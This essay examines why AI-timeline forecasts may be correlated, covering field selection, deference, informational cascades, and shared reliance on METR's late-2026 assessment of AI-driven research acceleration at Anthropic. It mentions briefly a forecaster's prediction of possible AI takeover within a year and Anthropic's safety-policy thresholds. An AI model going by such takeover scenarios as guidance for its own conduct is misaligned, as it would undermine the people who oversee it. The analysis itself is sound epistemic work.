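Career pressure can shape researchers' views without any instruction from a funder. If a few organisations provide most of the jobs, and the people who hire know one another, a young researcher may learn which views sound sensible. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined the AI safety community's forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, so that the same institutions recruit people, give them problems to work on and judge the results.

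Their study is an interpretive account of how a community works. It doesn't measure whether people who forecast later dates get fewer jobs or smaller grants, and no study seems to have done so. Researchers can also work at AI companies, which Barnes says pay extremely well and compete with METR for staff. This makes researchers less dependent on any one grantmaker, though an AI company isn't an obvious place to work for someone who expects AI progress to be slow.

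Forecasters often disagree openly about dates, which suggests that their careers don't depend on agreeing. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in Epoch's newsletter. Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take decades, partly because he doubted that AI systems could speed up AI research much without far more computing power for experiments. Epoch and the AI Futures Project have both received money from Tallinn.

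Epoch's main funder evidently didn't punish it for this, since it has given Epoch more than $25 million in 2026. Erdil left Epoch that spring to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, and two colleagues who were also sceptical of very short timelines went with him. They may just have wanted to start a company, but departures like theirs can narrow the range of views in a field even if nobody pushes anyone out.

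The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is evidence that no common view is strictly enforced. They could still share a mistaken assumption, for example about how well tests of AI systems predict their usefulness at work.

The remaining possibility is that the funder and its grantees were persuaded by the same arguments. The order of events fits this quite well, since Cotra finished her model in 2020, before Open Philanthropy made its first grants to Epoch, the Forecasting Research Institute or RAND. The funder had therefore already worked out a detailed view, and its later grantees could read the same report and judge it for themselves. This evidence is only circumstantial, because a funder with a detailed view is also well placed to choose grantees who share it.

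If funders and staff agree because the same arguments persuaded them, nobody has behaved badly. Finding new donors for Epoch would reduce Coefficient Giving's influence, but it wouldn't make the estimates more independent if the new donors and the staff had all read the same reports.

### Who joins the field

A group of forecasters can lean towards early dates even if no funder favours those dates and the members don't influence each other. Suppose 1,000 people with the right training independently form a view on when AGI will arrive. Those who expect it soon are more worried, and so more likely to join the field.

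| Expected date | People | Share who join the field | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| 2055 | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| 2075 | 250 | 2% | 5 |

The average date among all 1,000 people is 2055, but among the 155 who join it is about 2043, and the median member says 2035. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't narrow the twelve-year gap between the averages. Someone who knew the joining rates could restore the average of 2055 by counting each member who says 2035 as 2.5 people, each who says 2055 as 10 and each who says 2075 as 50, but nobody knows the rates for the real field.

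The members in the example may still be right. If AGI arrives in 2035, the field will have attracted the people who predicted it correctly. Some people may also join because they have studied the evidence closely, and that study may have led them to expect AGI sooner. In that case, the gap between members' and outsiders' estimates partly reflects what the members know.

Evidence of such a gap goes back more than a decade. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) used a collection of public predictions that MIRI had assembled. It sorted the forecasters into AI researchers, researchers working specifically on AGI, futurists and others, and converted each statement into the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

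AGI researchers expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic in each group and about sixty years between the least optimistic. AI Impacts thinks selection is a likely cause, since people who think AGI is achievable soon have more reason to work on it. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to anyone who chooses a career in AI.

People had volunteered these predictions in public, so the collection probably overrepresents those with something striking to say. Müller and Bostrom's survey avoids part of this problem because it put the same questions to defined groups. Attendees of AGI conferences gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave 2050. But only 29 of those 100 replied, compared with 72 of the 111 people approached at the AGI conferences.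 Neither comparison can show whether people held their views before entering the field or formed them from what they learned there. Testing that would require recording people's estimates before they entered the field and asking them again some years later.

Selection can also affect which arguments get developed. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues that people who find the case for existential risk from AI convincing spend years improving it, while those who don't usually work on something else. A newcomer who reads everything available will then find many polished arguments on one side and few on the other, regardless of which side is right. Sempere offers this as a reason for his own distrust and presents no data. The same reasoning applies to timelines,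 because someone who expects no AGI this century has little reason to spend a year writing about its arrival.

Funders have offered money for the missing arguments. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its views on AI. It published those views in advance, including a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. A major funder within the network therefore thought AGI was probably more than twenty years away. FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline for entries.

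Open Philanthropy then held its own AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes. The contest covered the probability of AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy announced six winners, most of whom argued that the danger was smaller than many in the network believed. Quintin Pope shared first place for an essay disputing that human evolution is evidence for a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities.

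The other first prize went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish for *AGI and the EMH*, the only winning essay mainly about timing. They argued that people who expected AI either to make them much richer or to kill them within a few decades would save less now, which would push up real interest rates. Long-term real rates were low, so investors didn't seem to expect such an AI within thirty years. Investors may not have thought about it carefully, but at least most of them have no connection to the network.

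The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to reward disagreement. But it was a tiny correction to the balance of arguments, since the whole prize fund was about half a percent of what Open Philanthropy has given Epoch. Some of Epoch's money, though, also paid for work by people who expected AGI late.

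## Deference: taking the estimate from someone else

Funding and hiring help determine who makes timeline estimates. But many people adopt their estimate from someone they trust, along with any errors in it.

### Deference and independent impressions

*Deference* means adopting another person's estimate, wholly or in part, because that person holds it. An *independent impression* is the estimate someone would give from the evidence alone, before adjusting for what others think. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* and the discussion below it, Sam Clarke (2022) treats other people's arguments as part of an independent impression if one finds them convincing. Someone who works through Ajeya Cotra's compute model and agrees with it is therefore not deferring to her, but someone who gives her date because she has thought about the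 question most is.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes complete deference as treating an adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. By that standard, someone who defers completely to a forecaster who published a report in 2020 should ask what date she would give after seeing the AI progress since then, instead of repeating the date in the report.

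Few people have time to build a model of AI progress, so deferring may well give them a better estimate than they could reach alone. But deference makes it harder to judge how much weight to give a date because many people agree on it. If someone says 2040 because a forecaster they trust says so, it is unclear how much their agreement adds to the evidence for that date.

### Goldman's guru

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that the followers add nothing to the guru's credibility, however many there are. He derives this from Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief.

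Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive before 2040, X(H) the leader's belief in H and Y(H) the follower's. Someone who learns that both believe H should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H), H) / P(Y(H) | X(H), not H)]

The first ratio measures how much more likely the leader is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The second measures what the follower's agreement adds. A blind follower repeats the leader's view whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds.

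Suppose hypothesis H has a 50% chance of being true, and the leader is four times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that the leader believes H then raises its probability to 80%. A thousand people who simply copy the leader's belief would leave it at 80%. If H is also believed by a second forecaster who is as reliable as the leader and whose errors are independent of the leader's, the probability rises to 94%.

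A follower who adopts the leader's view only 40% of the time still adds no evidence for it if that rate is the same whether the view is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Members of a community may therefore sometimes reject their leaders' dates and yet add no evidence when they agree, if they are just as likely to reject a correct date as a wrong one.

Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add support for a claim. They can reach it by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or they can hear the first believer's reasons, think of objections the first believer missed, and accept the claim only after answering them. So he already gives credit to critical followers. The harder cases are followers who never examine the claim itself.

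### Followers who choose their leader well

David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's overview of the debate, discusses his example of people who may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on her, that is a reason to trust her forecast, even though none of them could have made it.

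Coady later applied the idea to climate science. He argued that even if most climate scientists relied on the claims of a few colleagues, their acceptance of those claims would still be evidence for a layperson, because climate scientists can tell who does good work in their field. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive.

A numerical example shows roughly how much such followers could add. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. Followers can't judge H, but they have some skill at judging leaders. They adopt a good leader's view 80% of the time and a useless leader's view 40% of the time. H again starts at even odds.

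| Who believes H | Probability of H |
|---|---|
| The leader alone | 70% |
| The leader and one follower | 77% |
| The leader and two followers | 82% |
| The leader and any number of followers | never above 90% |
| The leader and one unconnected forecaster of the same kind | 84% |

Each follower helps confirm that the leader is a good forecaster, but once that is established, further followers add no information. One unconnected forecaster of equally uncertain quality adds more information than two followers.

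This result is consistent with Goldman's formula. A leader who is right is more likely to be a good one, and good leaders attract more followers. Followers therefore agree more often when H is true, so the second ratio is above 1. Coady's objection matters when the listener is unsure how good the leader is, as is usual with AI timelines.

Skill at choosing whom to defer to is also hardest to establish in this situation. People who rely on a meteorologist find out the next day whether it rained, but those who rely on an AGI forecaster can go only by that forecaster's record on nearer questions, such as how well Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario matched the following years.

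### Followers who check

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey defended followers on different grounds. She calls reliance on a source autonomous if the person assesses the source's reliability, watches for evidence against it and compares its claims with what they already believe. She holds that a belief formed this way can add support even if it rests entirely on the source. Someone who merely parrots the source adds none, but Lackey doesn't think such a person reasons well enough to count as the other experts' equal anyway.

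Zach Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates this with a logic exam. A student who wants to cheat sees that Anna has given one answer while Beth and Chad have given another, and knows that Chad copied from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer first, or at least confirmed that Beth was good at logic, his agreement adds some evidence for it. If he just copied it, the student has only one independent opinion for each answer.

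Barnett accepts this much, but argues that many careful and rational people can still count as only one opinion. In his example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of people tell it from their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everybody has equally good reason to trust their own, and nobody misapplies it. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions amount to a single use of one method.

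He proposes to measure dependence by how well an observer who knows one person's opinion could have predicted the other's. If the observer could have predicted it with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing. The less predictable the agreement was, the more the second opinion adds. Lackey's careful follower adds something under this test, because an observer couldn't be sure in advance that the source would pass the follower's check. A hundred people who run the same compute model with the same inputs, and make no mistakes, count as one person.

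### A researcher who checks one parameter

Real cases usually fall between copying an estimate and forming one independently. Suppose a researcher reads a report whose compute model gives a median of 2040. The model has five main parameters, one of which is how fast computer chips get cheaper. The researcher looks up chip prices, finds that the report has them right, and adopts 2040 as their own median without checking the other four parameters.

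Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report is sound, and that an unsound report has one flaw, equally likely to be in any of the five parameters. The researcher checks one parameter and adopts the report's median unless they find the flaw. They are certain to adopt the median if the report is sound and 80% likely to adopt it if the report is flawed. Their agreement therefore raises the probability that the report is sound from 50% to about 56%.

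A second researcher who also checks chip prices adds nothing to this, and neither would a hundred more. One who checks a different parameter raises the figure to about 63%. The figure therefore depends on how many different mistakes the readers would have caught between them. Researchers with the same training will probably check the same part, because it is the one they know how to check. *Value of independence between experts* similarly argues that groups of experts with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis. Real reports can also be wrong in their basic structure, which no check of a single parameter would reveal.

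Coady would also ask why the researcher picked this report. If they compared several and chose the one whose authors had the best record, the choice is some evidence of the report's quality. If they chose it because everybody in the office was reading it, the choice was predictable and adds very little evidence.

So the researcher's estimate should count for something, but far less than an independent estimate would. But anyone collecting timeline estimates will see only that another person said 2040.

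### How copying spreads

People can end up copying each other even if they are all rational and have evidence of their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to follow them regardless of private information. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* sets out the simplest version of the model, in which people decide one after another whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be worth something or nothing.

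The same reasoning applies to whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each person asked has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first person's evidence points to yes, so she says yes.
2. The second person's evidence also points to yes, so he says yes. If it had pointed to no, it would have exactly cancelled the first answer, and he would have tossed a coin.
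3. The third person's evidence points to no. It cancels the first answer, but the second answer still favours yes, though weakly, because it may have come from a coin toss. She works out a probability of 57% for yes, and says yes.
4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he says yes too, as does everybody after him.

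Nobody has reasoned badly, but others can no longer see the third person's evidence, or that of anyone who comes later. With these numbers, about a quarter of such crowds settle on the wrong answer, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of a single person working alone. If a hundred people had written down what their private evidence suggested before hearing anyone else, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

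Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the evidence of the first few people, however many join later. One strong piece of public news can change everyone's mind at once. When a community changes its mind quickly and together, it may be responding well to strong news, but it may also never have had much evidence for its earlier view.

The model only partly fits timeline estimates, because it depends on people giving coarse answers, such as yes or no. If everyone stated an exact probability and said which earlier answers they had taken into account, a later reader could work out each person's private evidence. Forecasters who publish full distributions and explain their reasoning come fairly close to this, unlike people who mention "around 2040" in conversation.

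The model is too optimistic in another respect. Its people know who answered when, so they recognise a follower and give that person's answer no weight. Forum readers usually don't know this, and may count the same opinion several times. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which Beatrice starts with a probability of 0.4 and moves to 0.6 by averaging her view with Adam's, which must have been 0.8. Charlie then arrives with a view of 0.4, averages it with the 0.8 he hears from Adam and the 0.6 he hears from Beatrice, and ends up at 0.6. The average of the three original views is only 0.53. Adam's opinion has received half of the total weight instead of a third, even though Beatrice and Charlie both seemed to act reasonably.

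### Ten people, and a survey

Clarke suspected that something like this had happened to AI timelines. He thought only a small fraction of the people who stated a timeline had formed an independent impression, and he seldom heard anyone explain how they had reached their view. If he was right, people were treating one another's estimates as independent when everything the community knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

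He expected this to make people overconfident, because they would think they had more evidence than they did, and to make groups of friends converge on similar dates for no good reason. People who never explain how they defer also have no chance to notice that they are doing it badly.

Clarke used ten only as an example and offered the whole idea as a suspicion. If it is right, even ten would overstate the number of independent estimates, because those ten people know one another's work and their errors are probably correlated too.

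A reader who replied to Clarke described a chain of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some new ability, and their reason was that smart people they trusted had said so. He asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The dozen opinions may therefore have been little more informative than one. The reader said that about a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, though the reader could no longer remember what the ability was.

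Clarke's post linked to a survey that asked people whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong replied. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions, each at least twice as common as any other answer. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano (founder of the Alignment Research Center) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder of MIRI). All other answers, including Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers, were well behind. Weighting first choices more heavily changed the order only slightly.

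The organisers then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, which they named after Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second cluster, and Kokotajlo alone formed a third. The five people respondents named most often therefore represented about three lines of thought, and the Open Philanthropy cluster came well ahead of the other two.

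This partly supports Clarke. When respondents relied on somebody else, they mostly chose from a very short list, which is even shorter after accounting for shared assumptions. But their own impressions were one of the two most common answers, which one wouldn't expect if the community only copied.

Neither finding is firm. The respondents volunteered, and the organisers didn't think they were representative even of forum users, let alone of everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. People with their own views may have been keener to take part, since having such views earns respect on these forums. Respondents also gave only a ranking, so someone who relied almost wholly on Cotra looks the same as someone who relied on her slightly more than on two others. Some of the people named less often may have deferred to those named most, in which case the survey understates how concentrated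 the influence was.

The answers are also old, dating from shortly before the release of ChatGPT and well before *AI 2027*. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so there is no comparable evidence of whom people defer to today. The list has probably changed, but it is not known whether it has grown longer.

### Reporting impressions separately

Clarke proposes that people say whom they are deferring to and how. In one of his examples, a person says that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but don't know whether they accept all of its assumptions. A listener can then treat the estimate as mostly Cotra's model with some new inputs.

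A more demanding practice is to give both an independent impression and a final view after deference. The final view is usually better for the person's own decisions because it uses more information. The impression is more useful to other people, who can combine it with other impressions without counting anyone's view twice. Charlie would have reached the right average if Beatrice had told him her independent impression was 0.4.

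Some forecasters already try to distinguish their own view from the one they reach after deferring to others. In a recent forum discussion of AI timelines, a participant gave a probability of perhaps 25% that AI research would be fully automated in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five. The participant deliberately kept these numbers close to their view before deference, to avoid starting a cascade. Taking other people's opinions into account made the distribution somewhat wider and its median later. The participant added that the two views are hard to separate completely, since even the view before deference came out of conversations with many people.

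That difficulty limits what the practice can achieve. One person who had taken the 2022 survey couldn't remember whether they had listed their own view, but thought they might have been too eager to claim one. They wrote that they had really had a mixture of confusion, disagreements with other people's methods and intuitions picked up from those around them. Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years had affected them more than they thought either method deserved. This is one person's recollection, but anyone who mistakes an absorbed opinion for their own will report it as an independent impression.

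People can also defer without realizing it when they hear a technical argument. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that someone given technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may believe the reasons persuaded them, when their trust in the speaker did. To avoid this, people would have to write down their own estimate before hearing anyone else's, as participants in the laboratory experiments did, but few people interested in AI timelines can still do that.

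Even honest impressions can share an error. If ten people read Cotra's report, examine its reasoning and find it convincing, they are not deferring in Clarke's sense, but they will all repeat any mistake they missed.

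## Shared evidence: one report, many revised forecasts

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is improving its AI. By 10 November, all six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. METR's report was about the current pace of progress at one company, so they had to work out for themselves what it implied about 2027.

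This differs from deference because each forecaster can reason alone. But they all rely on the same document, so any error in it reaches all of them.

### More readers or more reports

Suppose mistakes in a report shift every reader's date by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 6 years, and each reader also makes private errors with a standard deviation of 8 years. The variances, 36 and 64, add to 100, so each reader's total error has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the correlation ρ between any two readers' errors is 36/100, or 0.36.

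The average of n readers' dates has a variance of 36 + 64/n, so its typical error never falls below 6 years.

| Readers | Reports | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 10 | 1 | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.0 years |
| 10 (five for each report) | 2 | 4.9 years |

The last row assumes a second report that is as good as the first but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first report's. Ten people who divide their attention between the two reports forecast better than a thousand who all read the same one.

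Forecasters rarely rely on a single document. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Stephen Broomell and David Budescu model an expert as someone who weighs several cues. They derive the correlation between experts from the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with each other, and how the experts weight and use them. The correlation among the cues is central, so two forecasters who look at different indicators may still give similar dates because the indicators move together. The correlation Broomell and Budescu study includes harmless agreement between experts who are both right, but the same mechanism also spreads errors.

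### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore improved about as much in one year as in the previous two.

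Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

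METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff attribute far larger effects to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls they estimated the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but that METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. METR had already criticised Anthropic in a May 2026 review for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

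The main estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. But the index concentrates on tasks with easily verified results, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later normal years look fast.

Outsiders can do little to settle these questions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more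 than would be ideal. Its team also disagreed internally, and the doubling is what most members came to believe.

METR was also only partly independent of Anthropic in this work. Two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback, according to a passage of the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). The researchers could correct METR's misunderstandings, but METR may also have picked up some of theirs.

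### Who revised, and from what

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. This is roughly 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Raising METR's range of 1.3 to 3 to the same power gives about 1.2 to 2.4.

They hadn't expected this. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had a probability below 4%. That version used the settings of Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, who had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By the new figure, AI's contribution was five months ahead of their own *AI 2027* scenario.

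They then projected the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Main input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in productivity exponentially | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Anthropic's graph of its own work | Late 2027 |
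| Extend the productivity gain per point on the capabilities index | Self-reports and the index | December 2027, or July on another assumption |
| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7 | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Much of the input to these five methods comes from one company, Anthropic, either through METR or directly, so the dates in the last column do not independently confirm one another. Broomell and Budescu describe this situation. If Anthropic's benchmark results exaggerate how useful its models are for research, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason. Using several methods does help protect against a bad choice of curve, and the difference of more than a year between their dates gives some idea of how large that error could be.

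According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano were among the others who revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Christiano gave three days of talks and predicted very rapid progress, with an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Cotra described the investigation as the work of her METR colleagues and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

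When forum users were asked in 2022 whose timelines they deferred to, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano were among the five people they named most often. Anyone who still defers to them may now hold a view based on METR's report without having read it.

### Was the update overdue?

Mowshowitz thinks people should have made many of these revisions months ago. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that their internal progress was fast, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find. He made only minor changes to his own view, and he thinks a forecaster who needed a large update in November had made a mistake earlier.

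The published numbers give him some support. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. (The 1.7 covers the whole acceleration, while the AI Futures figure covers only the part due to AI.) METR's 1.9 was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval, so it can hardly explain why some forecasts moved by years.

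Earlier signs included a July estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), based on Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and concluded from standard economic models that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. His estimate is also for individual researchers, and doubling their output less than doubles the pace of overall progress if experiments still take as much computing power.

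There were decent reasons to wait, however. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have benefited from appearing to progress quickly. Its public documents also gave conflicting evidence. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

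Some forecasters had also said in advance what would change their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if that claim about Anthropic's Mythos model were true. He also expected credible internal measurements to change the views of people much more sceptical than he was. Herding is a less likely explanation for such updates, because these forecasters said what would change their minds before others had revised their forecasts.

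Mowshowitz is probably right that some forecasters were slow. But if they found a similar number persuasive only after METR endorsed it, they were relying on METR's credibility as well as its data. That can be reasonable, since METR had seen evidence they hadn't, but their forecasts now depend more on one organisation's judgement than someone looking only at the public numbers would think.

### How many observations the revisions are worth

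Good forecasters should change their minds together when strong evidence appears. If a satellite picks up an approaching storm, every meteorologist in the region should revise the forecast that afternoon. So the speed and similarity of the November revisions don't count against the people who made them.

But the revisions still rest mostly on one observation. If METR later concludes that the acceleration was only 1.3, AI's share of it would imply a speed-up of about 1.2, which is what Greenblatt expected before the report. Everyone who revised because of the report would then have the same reason to move back. Counting six authors, Christiano and Patel as eight confirmations would therefore mean counting METR's estimate eight times.

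Forecasters who studied the report before accepting it added a check on its quality, but only for the parts they could see. They could ask whether 1.9 follows from the published index scores, and Lifland and colleagues tested its implications against a detailed model. But none of them could have caught a mistake in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so their acceptance of that part is almost no evidence of its quality, however careful they were.

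### What would count as a check

A second team could examine the same internal data without any of it becoming public. It might find errors in METR's analysis or judge the role of AI differently, but it would inherit any errors in the data. Anthropic's own analysis, which McCandlish promised within weeks, will have the same weakness, and the company has a stake in the answer.

Outsiders will be able to check the benchmark scores if Anthropic releases the models behind them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If independent testers gave these models much lower scores than Anthropic did, the estimate would fall. Such tests would be a good check on the scores, but not on whether the index measures the abilities that matter for research.

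Independent evidence has to come from other measures. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Tuning a model to a benchmark doesn't by itself produce more discoveries. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms make each chip more valuable. These measures are noisy, and revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to research, but most of their errors have little to do with Anthropic's internal scores.

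Two studies provide only partial support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models. It appeared in April, so it can't confirm what happened inside Anthropic over the following six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models, which other groups can also test. But the study is by METR, and according to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

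The most useful check would be for people outside METR to run a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google, using a different index. A doubling there would show that AI can speed up a leading company's research this much, which matters more to most of the revised forecasts than Anthropic's exact figure. It wouldn't prove that METR was right about Anthropic, because the companies could differ.

### The time-horizon series

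Forecasters were using METR's work as a common input well before November. Its best-known product is a graph of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates this series. In April 2026, the project brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, partly because time horizons were growing faster. The team estimated that they were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

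A small difference in the doubling time changes the forecast date a lot. Suppose a model can do 16-hour tasks today and a forecaster wants to know when one will do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That requires seven doublings, which take just over four years at seven months each and a little over two years at four months each. If the true doubling time is seven months but the series suggests four, everyone who extrapolates from it will be about 21 months too early.

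The AI Futures Project has called the METR series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the graph, and Transformer says it regularly cites it too. Many people outside the network have therefore probably drawn on the same measurements as its members.

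An error in METR's time-horizon series would affect all of these forecasts. To measure a model's limits, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this made it hard to put an upper bound on the model's abilities, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The tasks are also well defined and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. The Anthropic index has the same limitation, so its agreement with the time horizons isn't good evidence about messier work.

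### Asking the same few language models

Forecasters have recently gained another common source, language models, which they can ask to find evidence, check a calculation or suggest a probability. Only a few companies make the leading models, and Spiro found in a study of resolved Metaculus questions that models from different companies made strongly correlated errors, though the study's method probably exaggerated the correlation. Two forecasters who never speak to each other may therefore get the same mistaken advice.

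Researchers already use AI models in their work on AI progress. Kwa states that Claude checked the mathematics in his note and that no second human did, although the note is about how much Claude and similar tools help researchers. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models during the November assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Neither case shows that a model introduced an error, and a person can verify algebra or code afterwards.

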